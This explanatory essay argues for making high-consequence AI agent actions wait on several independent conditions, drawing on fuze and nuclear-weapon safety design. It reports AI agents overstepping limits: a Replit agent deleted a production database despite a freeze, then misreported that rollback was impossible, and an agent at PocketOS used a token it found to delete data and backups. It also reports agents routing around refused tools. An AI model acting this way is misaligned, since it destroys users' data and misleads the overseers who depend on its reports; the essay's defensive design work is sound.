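# Requiring several independent conditions before a high-consequence AI action runs

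## Why make an AI action wait for several separate conditions?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act on outside systems, such as databases, payment services or machine controllers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 of these tools, defines them as functions that an agent can call to read, analyse or change its surroundings; some execute payments. Most of what agents do is easy to reverse, but deleting a company's live records, sending a large transfer to the wrong account or opening a valve at the wrong moment is not. Weapon engineers handle such actions by keeping a device inert until several separate things have happened, chosen so that no single accident can cause them all. The same design can protect software by blocking a dangerous command until several conditions hold, with no single fault, mistake or attacker able to satisfy them all.

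In a widely reported case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was testing an agent made by Replit, whose service writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Nine days into the experiment, the agent deleted his production database, which held live data, even though he had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. Fortune (2025) put the loss at records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

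Lemkin imposed the freeze only by telling the agent about it, as with any other instruction, and by his own count he told it "eleven times in ALL CAPS". The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of The Register's report, also reports his conclusion that users could not enforce a freeze on such a service. When he tried again on 20 July, the agent broke the new freeze in the first exchange of the day. SaaStr's own account points to another cause, which Lemkin had not known about: development and live use shared one database, so an agent experimenting with a half-built program could write to real records.

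When asked what had happened, the agent generated messages stating that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's account of its own motives is more output from the same model, and this one got a simpler matter wrong in the same exchange. Its messages to Lemkin stated that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, while Lemkin's post of 19 July credits the rollback function. In both accounts, the data was recovered because a copy existed and Lemkin did not rely on the agent's claims.

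Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss a project with the agent without changing the code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit has taken the separation furthest. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database reach the production database only when the user publishes the program, and the user must first approve any change that the service flags as one that could remove data. Customers also have seven days to recover a production database they removed by mistake, and Replit's saved checkpoints now include the database's contents along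 with the code.

### An instruction and a gate

Lemkin's freeze reached the model as text, alongside the task, the code, the error messages and the rest of the conversation, and the model's next action depended on all of it together. A clear prohibition makes the forbidden action less likely but still possible, and the chance of at least one violation grows over a long session. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule at each step where it could, independent of the other steps. Over a thousand such steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Writing the rule in capital letters may lower the chance per step, but nobody can tell from the wording by how much.

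Under Replit's later arrangement, the agent has no write access to live data, so it cannot change that data even if it misreads its instructions. A gate, unlike an instruction not to act, makes an action impossible until every required condition holds. It has to sit somewhere that the agent's output cannot alter, such as the database server or the service that holds the passwords. A condition is one requirement that the gate checks; in Replit's publishing step, the user's approval is one. Engineers in other fields use the word interlock for any device that prevents an action until a stated condition is true, such as the switch that keeps a microwave oven off while its door is open.

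A gate can make a false permission, letting through an action it should block, or a false refusal, blocking an action it should let through. For a database deletion, a false permission is far more harmful because it may end a business, while a false refusal may waste an afternoon. Designers therefore make such gates fail-safe, which means that a fault or missing information leaves the action blocked. If the service that reports on backups stops responding, a fail-safe gate blocks the deletion, just as it would if there were no backup.

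*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that set out eight design principles for computer security, gives a further reason for this choice. It argues that a system should deny access by default and list the circumstances that permit it, an idea it credits to E. Glaser in 1965. A mistake in such a list usually shows up as a refusal, and somebody complains. If the system instead lists what to forbid, a mistake tends to let something through, and in ordinary use nobody may notice. The drawback of the safer method is more false refusals, which matter because people who meet a gate that blocks sensible work all day will look for ways to switch it off.

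### The same command, with and without an undo

A high-consequence action is one that, if wrong, causes severe harm that no one can undo soon enough to matter. The command alone does not determine whether an action is high-consequence. In April 2026 an agent used a single call to delete the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups stored on the same disk volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the company was down for 30 hours.

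The hosting company, Railway, published its own explanation in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to that account, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated, decided that deletion was a reasonable step, and found a token on the user's machine. A token is a string of characters that software uses as a password, and this one gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a deletion command through Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send commands to the service. A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the deletion through the API took effect immediately.

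Railway, which keeps offsite copies in case it loses a data centre, recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). It then gave the API the same 48-hour delay, a change that Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) attributes directly to the incident. The same command that could once destroy a business's records immediately can now be reversed for two days.

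In Sweden, a finished season of the television competition *The Challenge* disappeared from a production server weeks before broadcast. The programme director blamed a failed backup system, and the makers had to cut the season again from raw footage. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) relays a newspaper's unnamed sources, who say that an AI agent deleted it. The broadcaster's investigation blamed "the human factor" and not AI, so the agent's role remains in dispute. The backup's role is undisputed, since the makers could have restored the season from a working copy.

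The cheapest protection is therefore often an undo, and an organisation should add one wherever it can before building anything more elaborate. But undo has limits. Nobody can recall an email that the customer has read, and a bank may fail to recover a payment that the recipient has already moved on. A delay of 48 hours helps only if somebody notices the problem within that time. Recovery also takes time, and 30 hours is a long wait for a car rental firm with customers at the counter. At PocketOS, the command that destroyed the database also destroyed the backups. Gates should be used for the actions that no available undo covers well.

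### Two keys

Railway's API checked only that a caller had a valid token before it ran a command. This rule had worked for automated deployment scripts for years, but it didn't distinguish between a script that its owner had written for the purpose and an agent that had come across the token in a file, so finding the token was enough to pass the check.

Computer security has used the term "separation of privilege" for this kind of requirement since 1975. It is one of the eight principles in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. The principle is that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. They credit Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear launch system that fires only if two people each give the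 correct command. Within a computer, they wrote, the principle applies whenever access depends on two or more conditions.

Their argument for two keys depends on keeping the keys apart. Once the lock is in place, its owner can give each key to a different program, organisation or person, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can defeat the lock. A second key kept in the same place as the first adds almost nothing. At PocketOS, if the file had held a second required token, the agent would only have had to read one more line to get it.

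Another principle on the list, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Railway's 48-hour delay covered the dashboard but not the API, so it did not apply to the agent's command. The command also named a storage volume rather than a database, so a filter that checked only for database commands would have missed it.

### Unattended work

Agents now take many of their actions without a person looking at each one. In late October 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, for most individual and team subscribers. The software used to ask the user to approve each action, but an automated check now reviews it, lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic reports that in its own tests this check caught more dangerous commands than manual review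 did. It also found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent. The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also describe a sharp rise in the number of agents in use and in their autonomy.

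Few of these actions are dangerous. Anthropic's figures from early 2026, as summarized by Darwin, put the irreversible share at 0.8 per cent of agent actions. A typical example is an email to a customer. About 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, though the count predates the new default. At that irreversible rate, a firm whose agents take 100,000 actions a month would have about 800 it could not reverse, and only some of those could do severe harm. The low share makes heavy protection practical, since a gate that takes ten minutes per use is tolerable on a handful of actions a month but not on every file edit.

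### A request to delete a database

The running example is an agent that manages a company's servers and asks to delete a production database. The company has moved its orders to a new system, and the agent concludes that nobody uses the old one. It may well be right, and deleting the database would then save money and remove personal data the company no longer has reason to keep. But the agent may have confused two similar names, missed a billing program that reads the old records once a month, or got the idea from text an outsider planted in a document. The gate receives the same command whether the agent is right or wrong, so it needs facts from elsewhere, for instance that no program has read the database for 40 days, that a tested backup exists on other storage, and that the person responsible for the data wants it deleted.

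Whether these count as three conditions or as one depends on where the facts come from. If the agent supplies the usage figure, reports on the backup and writes the summary that the responsible person reads before approving, a single error by the agent can satisfy all three. Assigning the checks to different people or teams does not fix this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that independence is a property of a pair of checks and that somebody has to measure it, because two teams with separate managers and budgets may rely on the same AI model and share its blind spots. By the same argument, a person who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

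Software agents add a difficulty that weapon designers did not face in the same form. The fuze of an artillery shell waits for physical signs of launch, and the shell cannot work out what those signs are or produce them some other way. An agent, even one with no hostile purpose, can read the documentation of its own gate, see which requests pass, and try a different tool when one is refused. Under Anthropic's auto mode, agents are meant to look for another route after a refusal, and this is usually useful. Bengio and colleagues call AI behaviour that undermines control "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". A condition on the database deletion must therefore work even when the agent knows exactly what the gate checks, can finish its task only if the check passes, and can write to many of the places where the gate might get its facts.

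## How does a fuze know that it has been launched?

A fuze is the device that sets off the explosive in a shell, bomb or missile. It spends nearly all its life in crates, trucks and ships' magazines, where it has to stay inert through drops, vibration, heat, lightning and radar beams. After a real launch, it has to become ready to fire quickly, without anyone there to confirm that the launch was real. Engineers call this change arming, and a firing signal has no effect until it has happened.

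The simplest case is a shell fired from a rifled gun. The burning propellant accelerates the shell sharply, and the spiral grooves in the barrel make it spin. One lock in the fuze releases only under that acceleration and another only under that spin, and the fuze cannot arm until both have released. A shell dropped on a concrete floor gets a shock but no spin, and a shell that rolls down a ramp turns without the shock. Firing always produces both the acceleration and the spin. The independence of the two conditions matters in all other situations, where a knock or a fault may imitate one but should not be able to imitate the other as well. Smooth-barrelled mortars do not give their bombs this spin, so the fuzes in those bombs need a different second sign.

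The locks are in a part of the fuze called the safety and arming device. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a guide to thirty years of practice at the US Navy's weapons centre in China Lake, California, argues for keeping this device separate from everything else in the weapon, because each added function makes it harder to balance safety and reliability. The device may have no more than one safety failure in a million opportunities, and it must also work when it should, with a reliability of up to 0.995. A gate held to the same figures would tolerate false refusals at roughly 5,000 times the rate of false permissions.

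Fowler applies the same priority when classifying failures. A fuze that arms when it should not is a safety failure, even if nothing explodes. If a fuze stays safe because the signs of launch were wrong, it has worked as designed, and Fowler does not call it a dud, although the weapon is wasted. The current US standard also sets a low threshold for calling a fuze armed. Its definition, quoted in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018), counts a fuze with a barrier between its explosive parts as armed once the barrier would fail to stop the explosion in 0.5 per cent of cases, or 1 in 200.

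### Two environments

In fuze engineering, an environment is a physical state that the fuze senses from outside the weapon, such as launch acceleration or the pressure of passing air. According to the U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off accidentally. The requirement for two independent environments began with the fuzes of the Second World War. According to the same source, most of the safety rules that fuze engineers now follow were adopted because soldiers and civilians had died.

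The American rules are in MIL-STD-1316, the military standard for fuze safety. The earliest edition cited in Janow's *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)* is a Navy document of June 1967. The core rule in revision D (1991), as Fowler gives it, is that a fuze must have at least two independent safety features that prevent arming, each released by a different environment. At least one feature must be released by something that happens after the weapon first moves during launch, or after it has left the launcher.

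Requiring the fuze to wait for motion rules out a large class of accidents. A maintenance crew can power up a missile, test its electronics and send it launch commands while it sits on a trolley, but they cannot make it fly there. An action that starts a launch can also count as an environment under the rule, but only if its signal irreversibly commits the weapon to completing the launch.

Requiring two features also makes the safety target easier to check. It is impractical to test a device enough times to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate. Fowler notes that with two features, each can fail as often as once in a thousand opportunities, a rate that a test programme can demonstrate, and the combined rate is still one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Fowler adds that the rates can be multiplied only if the features are completely independent.

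NATO has a parallel standard, STANAG 4187, and for some years designers had to comply with both. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) described a draft of revision F that would absorb NATO's newer requirements and stand alone. Under the draft, a fuze could arm only through a sequence of actions that followed from environments sensed during and after launch, and the parts that controlled arming could do nothing else. The final revision F came out on 18 August 2017. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) reports that work on revision G had started by August 2026 and that NATO promulgated STANAG 4187 in June 2022.

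### Choosing the signs of launch

A fuze's two safety features are only as reliable as the environments chosen to release them. Sauerlaender (2001), in *Design Methodology for Safe and Arm Devices*, calls choosing the right environments the most significant contributor to the device's safety, and wants designers to do it before they draw anything. Fowler gives eight principles for choosing them, which amount to sensing the launch directly, picking conditions that occur at no other time in the fuze's service life, and requiring those conditions to occur in the right order and at the right time.

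The first three principles are about directness. The safety features should be entirely inside the safety and arming device, the sensing should happen there too whenever possible, and as little as possible should come between the thing sensed and the lock it releases. Sauerlaender compares two ways of using launch acceleration. In one, the acceleration pushes the lock aside. In the other, a sensor turns the acceleration into an electrical signal, which travels through wires, amplifiers and a processor to a device that turns it back into movement. Sauerlaender counts eight steps in this longer route, and each adds parts that can fail. A failure elsewhere in the weapon could also feed in a signal close enough to the right one to release the lock.

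The fourth principle is that the chosen environment should occur nowhere else in the fuze's service life, so that its presence is good evidence of a launch. Fowler warns against picking an environment just because it is easy to sense. Very few usable environments are unique, as Sauerlaender concedes, so designers usually have to settle for one that is very different from all the others in strength or duration. The guide's checklist therefore includes the questions of under what circumstances, "any, even unusual ones", the same environment might occur, and how probable that is. It is hard to list every such circumstance. Sauerlaender mentions an optical-fibre tripwire that lasted only until dusk because rabbits loved the taste of its coating.

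Two more principles concern energy. Releasing a safety feature should take a lot of energy, so that a chance input is less likely to release it. The energy that arms the fuze should come, where possible, from the launch or flight, so that a fuze in a crate lacks both the energy to arm and the conditions that allow arming.

A fuze can be designed to accept each sign of launch only within a short window and in the expected order. If it spins before it accelerates, for example, the locks stay closed. The signs should also be strong enough and last long enough for the fuze to verify a safe distance. The shock from a fall is too brief to pass this check.

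The arming delay, the time or distance between launch and arming, is meant to provide that distance. A warhead that armed as it left the launcher could kill the crew if it went off. According to Janow, the Army's reviewers consider the weapon far enough away when the crew has a one-in-10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment that would have a 50 per cent chance of breaking exposed skin. Fowler accepts a shorter distance for some weapons, because a target that survives may shoot back.

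The permitted risk of early arming rises as the launch proceeds. According to the DEVCOM Armaments Center's summary of the standard, the Army's limits are one in a million before launch, one in 10,000 before the munition leaves the launch tube and one in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance. The limits probably loosen because a proper launch releases some of the safety features along the way, leaving fewer to stop a fault from arming the fuze early.

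Launch acceleration satisfies most of Fowler's principles. The device can sense it internally, it can move the lock by itself, it lasts long enough to confirm the distance, and in many weapons nothing in storage or transport resembles it. The Navy's Mark Series of safety and arming devices, which began with the Terrier missile in 1957, relies on it, and by 1999 the Navy had put more than 175,000 of them into service with no safety failures. That record cannot confirm the one-in-a-million target by itself. If each device counts as one opportunity for failure, no failures in 175,000 rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about one in 58,000, so confidence that the rate is lower than that has to come from the design.

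Other weapons provide fewer signs of launch. If a munition never accelerates at more than 1 g, its fuze cannot use acceleration as a sign of launch. Free-fall bombs encounter so few distinctive conditions after release that their fuzes tend to be much more complex than those of guided missiles. Because these conditions differ between weapons, a fuze that is safe in one may be unsafe or useless in another. Janow complains that some contractors and defence officials have implied to potential customers that a design certified once would automatically pass in a new application.

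### When two features amount to one

The Army Fuze Safety Review Board, an independent panel formed in 1970, reviews new fuze designs for the US Army. It now has seven voting members from different Army commands and 13 expert advisers (Barth, 2026, *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes*). In 2011, Janow, then the board's chair, explained how it judged whether two safety features were independent.

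The "failure or subversion" of one feature must not affect how the other performs. Subversion is the wider term because it also covers a feature that works but has been bypassed. One way to check is to remove one feature and see whether the other still works. For example, the board has asked for rough-handling tests with the launch lock missing.

The features must also sense different environments. Velocity and acceleration don't count as different, because velocity is acceleration added up over time, so whatever produces one tends to produce the other. For the same reason, the board would not allow two locks that both release under launch acceleration. Even if they shared no parts, one sufficiently violent jolt would open both. Multi-stage rockets can be an exception, because each stage gives its own push and the fuze can require the second push to come within a set time after the first.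 An accident is unlikely to reproduce that pattern.

Each of the two safety features in a fuze must also block arming directly, so that either is enough if the other breaks. This rule forbids what Janow calls "a lock on a lock", such as a padlock that holds a door's bolt in place. Somebody who snaps the bolt can open the door without touching the padlock. Fowler admits that total independence is impossible, and gives the example of two mechanical locks that both rely on the same housing.

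Two conditions in an electronic fuze can share a weakness if their signals take the same form. Fowler describes a fuze with two inputs, one indicating that the crew intends to launch the missile and the other that the missile has made its first manoeuvre. These conditions become true at different times, but both reach the fuze as a steady voltage on a wire, and the missile's ordinary power supply runs at a higher voltage than either. If power leaks onto the input lines, that single fault satisfies both conditions while the missile is still in its rack.

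Fowler calls this a common-mode failure. Janow explained that the draft of revision F separated two ideas that engineers had often confused. In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as heat, disables several components, which may fail in different ways. In a common-mode failure, several components fail in the same way, such as by sticking open, and the causes may differ. Under those definitions, the stray voltage is a common cause. The draft required designers to minimise the potential for such causes in at least two of the safety features.

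Safety features can also share a weakness through their logic chips. If all the features run on such chips, at least two must use dissimilar kinds, and designers must separate the features physically and functionally, according to Hughes (2011), in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices*. Two copies of a chip would share any flaw in its design. The rules also call for the least complex chip that can practically do the job, since a more complex one may have modes of operation that nobody has recognised, and they forbid reprogrammable chips.

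The board prefers environments to events because of the same concern. An event is something that happens inside the weapon or a signal that the weapon generates, such as the cable to the aircraft disconnecting, the fins unfolding, a thruster firing, or the guidance system signaling normal operation. Each of these normally accompanies a launch, but a fault inside the weapon can also cause it. Fowler's example is a battery that stays dormant until launch. Its power seems like good evidence of a launch, but such batteries are known to start by accident, and a fuze that relied on this sign would then lose one of its two protections.

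Some weapons have no good second environment for the fuze to sense. The board may then accept an event instead, but it wants extra logic, such as a check that the event occurs within a particular time window. An umbilical cable that came loose in a depot would then not satisfy the condition, because no launch would have started the timer.

### When a computer reports the launch

Barth reports that electronics and software have replaced most of the mechanical parts in today's fuzes. Guided weapons now also carry motion sensors and a computer that follows their flight, and a fuze that used the output of these would not need its own sensors. Fowler sorts the signals that an electronic fuze might receive into five types, and the important difference between them is how much the fuze can verify.

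A simple signal is the direct output of a sensor, or a single change from off to on. Most designers of electronic fuzes prefer simple signals. Because these signals carry so little information, Fowler wants the sensor to be inside the fuze and to serve only the safety function. A dynamic signal changes over time in an expected pattern, which the fuze can check the signal against. The best dynamic signals can arise only from flight. Fowler's example is the output of an alternator on a turbine engine.

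A synthetic signal is a computer program's imitation of such a pattern. Suppose the weapon's guidance computer follows the flight, concludes that both launch environments have occurred, and sends the fuze one signal for each. If the computer malfunctions and runs that part of its program on the ground, the fuze receives the same two signals and cannot distinguish the fault from a launch. Both safety features therefore depend on one computer, even though a diagram would show two conditions with separate inputs. That computer would itself have to meet the one-in-a-million standard, which Fowler regards as workable in theory but too expensive in most cases and, from experience, impractical. A gate that gets all its facts from the agent, as in the database example, has the same weakness.

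Fowler describes an "intelligent signal" meant to fix this problem. The computer still sends the message, but the message must include unique information from the sensors, which the fuze checks. The safety of this method depends on the coding, which must prevent a malfunctioning computer from producing a valid message about an event that has not happened. Fowler thinks the added complexity is worthwhile only when the sensors have to be remote and the expected signal has too few features of its own to verify.

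The Army board's answer is simpler. Janow would let raw sensor readings pass through the guidance computer to the fuze, provided that the computer does not modify them and the fuze does its own processing. The board does not regard this as a significant cost or complication. If the guidance computer processes the readings instead, it becomes critical to safety and needs certification, which is expensive and cumbersome. The board still prefers separate sensors for guidance and safety. The draft of revision F applies the requirement more generally. Any component, including software, that helps to enable a safety feature and that designers cannot isolate from the rest of the weapon counts as part of the fuze and has to meet the whole standard.

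Lalbahadur's quiz for fuze designers includes an example of an invalid arming environment in which, after the launch command, the munition's guidance processor confirms that an accelerometer has recorded 10 g for eight seconds. This looks much safer than relying on a voltage that might be stray, because few accidents in a warehouse could produce that much acceleration for that long. But one of the answer choices for why it is invalid is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. The processor could send the confirmation by mistake when the munition had not accelerated.

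In the last of Fowler's types, the processed signal, a central unit checks the environments and then sends a coded command to one or more firing units, which arm when they receive it. Critics object that a single command at the wrong moment could arm the warhead. Defenders reply that a false command takes two failures, because the signal has to come at the wrong time and also carry the correct code. Fowler thought that no block diagram could settle the argument and that reviewers would have to examine the finished circuitry. In 1999 the guide rejected the approach for weapons that needed only one firing unit, but predicted that it would spread as more weapons needed several. Each unit must also meet a stricter limit when a weapon has more than one. Two units share the one-in-a-million allowance, so neither may exceed one in two million.

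The approach did spread far enough to get its own guidance. The U.S. Army's *Guidelines For the Design of Low Voltage Command-Arm (LVCA) Distributed Fuzing Systems* (2019) describes acceptable architectures and signal formats for fuzes that arm on a remote electrical command. The review board had already compromised on a related kind of munition, which senses its launch and then waits for a command to arm and burst at a precise point, possibly above friendly troops. The board accepted a design that used stored energy for the final step, which the standards discourage, after tests and analysis indicated that any credible accident would still require at least two safety features to fail. Janow presented the decision to other fuze engineers and asked whether there was a better way.

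Drones are making the rule harder to apply. A small drone takes off gently and may come back to the person who launched it, so its fuze cannot use the violent, one-way launch that arms a shell. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list a new guideline for remotely controlled fuzes, meant to make those on armed drones safe and recoverable. They also cite a July 2025 memo in which the US Secretary of War tells weapons boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones.

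## How do nuclear weapons tell a deliberate command from an accident?

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the bombs fell on farmland. Each bomb had several safeguards in series and could explode only if all of them released. Like the locks in a fuze, most were designed to release when the bomb showed signs of having left the aircraft and falling. In one of the bombs, the accident released every safeguard except one switch.

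Engineers from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the overall safety of US nuclear weapons, examined both bombs within weeks. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, summarises their findings. In the bomb they called Weapon 1, pins held back the device that started the internal power supply. The crew could pull these pins from the cockpit with a cord, but the aircraft's break-up pulled them first. According to a 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie, quoted in Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013), the pins came out only if moved horizontally, and the twisting of the weapons bay moved them that way.

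As Weapon 1 dropped out of the aircraft, its power came on, just as it would in an attack. The pressure switches that were meant to confirm the descent closed. The parachute opened, a timer ran out, and impact with the ground triggered the firing signal. The signal had no effect because the arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still on safe.

Apart from the pins, nothing in this sequence malfunctioned. The bomb had left the aircraft and was falling, so the devices that checked for these conditions gave correct readings. But they would have given the same readings if the crew had dropped the bomb deliberately instead of it falling out of a wreck. One accident could therefore satisfy all the devices, however many the designers had put in series.

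Weapon 2 came less close to exploding. Its parachute failed to open, and it hit the ground before its timer had finished. When the recovery team dug out its arm/safe switch, the indicator pointed to "arm". Sandia concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to detonate. According to Brodie's review, the bomb's conventional explosive went off on impact, but Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reports that neither bomb's did. Wolfgang is probably right, because the recovery team found the explosive crumbled but undetonated.

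Accounts also differ on how many safeguards the bomb had. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor who in 1969 reviewed the accident, counted four, three of which failed. The physicist Ralph Lapp had earlier written that the fall set off five of six interlocks. Jones and Lapp agree that one switch was left. *Brush with Catastrophe?*, which relays Lapp's version, also reports that a University of North Carolina academic named Schroeer doubted that either bomb could have gone off.

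Switches of that type had operated by mistake in "some 30-some incidents", according to an engineer in a film that Sandia made for its own staff, which Wellerstein quotes. A simple electrical signal could move one, and Brodie argued that nobody could rule out a stray current reaching the wire in a severe accident. Jones also thought it credible that a short circuit could have armed the bomb as the aircraft broke up. The last safeguard was therefore vulnerable to the same accident as the others, and in 1961 it happened to hold. Jones concluded that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role", as The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports.

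A fix already on its way kept the internal power off whenever the arm/safe switch was on safe, but neither Goldsboro bomb had received it. A few weeks later another B-52 crashed, near Yuba City, California, with bombs that had the fix. The power supply in one of them came on anyway. Investigators thought a short circuit had probably bypassed the switch.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

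Crews protected early nuclear weapons more simply, by keeping the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserting it only when needed. Without the capsule, a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, manufacturers sealed the material inside the weapon, which made it ready sooner and allowed it to fit on a missile, but safety then depended on the electrical system.

Designers at first protected weapons against particular kinds of accident. In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy taxiway and burned, exposing its five bombs to extreme cold and then intense heat. According to Wolfgang, the designers had not anticipated that combination. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the military with the weapon laboratories, required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion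 be at most one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million in each accident.

Sandia's response was a set of principles meant to hold even in accidents that nobody had thought of. Isolation means keeping electrical and other energy away from the parts that could set off the weapon, with barriers and with switches that stay off. But the weapon must also work when the president orders its use, so there must be a way to let the energy through. Incompatibility means that the signal that does this is unlike anything that nature or nearby equipment produces. For example, Wolfgang says that a designer should not choose a form of electricity that the commercial power supply also delivers. Inoperability means that some part the weapon needs must fail beyond repair before the isolation gives way.

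Weapon designers apply these principles with two kinds of component. A strong link blocks the energy needed to arm or fire the weapon, even during an accident, and lets it through only when it receives the right signal. A weak link is a part the weapon needs to work, and it fails early and permanently in an accident such as a fire.

Wolfgang shows how strong links and weak links work together in two imagined accidents. In the first, a truck carrying a warhead hits a power line. The weak link survives, so the warhead could still function, but two strong links keep the electricity out. In the second, the truck also burns. The heat will eventually make the strong links unreliable, but long before that it destroys the weak link, which disables the warhead. Wolfgang compares this to putting a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. Engineers usually try to remove common causes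 of failure, but here they make use of the fire's effect on both kinds of link.

Sandia supported the three principles with independent safety subsystems. It judged that no single device could meet the one-in-a-million limit, so it required two subsystems, each with a limit of about one in 1,000, much as fuze engineers require two features. In the 2018 tutorial *Evolution of the Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Design Safety Principles*, Brewer still teaches the three principles, along with layers of safety features that have independent causes of failure.

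Older weapons stayed in service for years without these protections. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they could not calculate how unsafe some of these weapons were. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement were acceptable because no accidental nuclear explosion had happened. That was weak evidence of safety, because Weapon 1 had not exploded either.

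### The unique signal

A strong link can block stray electricity only if it can distinguish that electricity from a real command. Sandia began developing its method for this, the unique signal, in the early 1970s. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes the signal's purpose as an unambiguous communication of human intent.

The signal is a long sequence of events, each either A or B. A separate component holds the correct order, called the pattern, and stays physically apart from the weapon system. To use the weapon, an operator inserts this component, and a reader sends the first event to the strong link. The strong link compares it with the first event of the pattern built into its mechanism. If the two match, the mechanism advances one step and waits for the next event. If they differ, it locks in a safe position. Anything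 that registers as neither A nor B has no effect. The strong link opens only after the last correct event.

Spray and Cooper compare the process to a maze in which every junction offers two paths and nobody can turn back, so one wrong choice ends the attempt. The protection comes from the number of events and their order. The designers do not try to prevent a single accidental A or B event, which a loose wire could easily produce.

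An earlier idea was to pick one electrical waveform, forbid designers to use it in any other equipment, and treat its arrival as the command. Sandia rejected this because engineers would have had to prove that nothing in the weapon system could produce the waveform, even in a crash, and because they could not find a waveform that no designer would ever want to use.

With the unique signal, engineers only need to know how the strong link and the device through which the pattern enters behave in an accident. They do not have to predict what a burning aircraft's cables and computers will do, as long as this equipment carries each event separately, stores no information about the pattern, and treats every event the same way. Spray and Cooper use the telephone as an analogy. If a caller gives the exchange a complete message, a fault might send it to the wrong person or deliver its parts in another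 order, but an exchange that receives only one simple item per call never holds enough of the message to do either.

Storing the pattern in the equipment is dangerous in two ways. A fault could replay it, or the equipment could use it to correct or discard wrong events, so the strong link would never receive the mistake that would lock it. Some aircraft had the second weakness. Their crews typed a short code on a keyboard, and a device further along expanded it into the full sequence. The device could not produce most of the wrong sequences, so the strong link lost most of its chances to lock.

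Checking and training can also leave a copy of the signal pattern in the system. Checking a signal against a stored original requires keeping that original, and a real pattern sent during training may remain in a computer's memory until a live weapon is connected. Spray and Cooper therefore recommend a different, deliberately regular pattern for tests. To find any stored knowledge of the real pattern, they ask what would have to change if the weapon used another one. Any part of the channel that would have to change holds some of the current pattern. The same question would have exposed the weakness at PocketOS, where the file that the agent read would have needed editing whenever the token changed.

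### Estimating the chance of a match

If an accident produced As and Bs like tosses of a fair coin, the chance of matching a pattern of n events would be (1/2)ⁿ. Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, explains that engineers cannot claim a figure that low because the wiring layout and program logic of damaged equipment make some outputs more likely than others. Nobody knows which outputs are more likely, but Spray and Cooper insist that this uncertainty does not make the outputs random.

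As an invented example, suppose a ten-event pattern has nine As and one B. A fair coin would match it once in 1,024 attempts, but a fault that produced an A nine times out of ten would match it about once in 26 (0.9⁹ × 0.1). Spray and Cooper therefore judge every pattern by the mix of events most likely to reproduce it. For a pattern with five As and five Bs, that is an equal mix, which has a one in 1,024 chance of matching.

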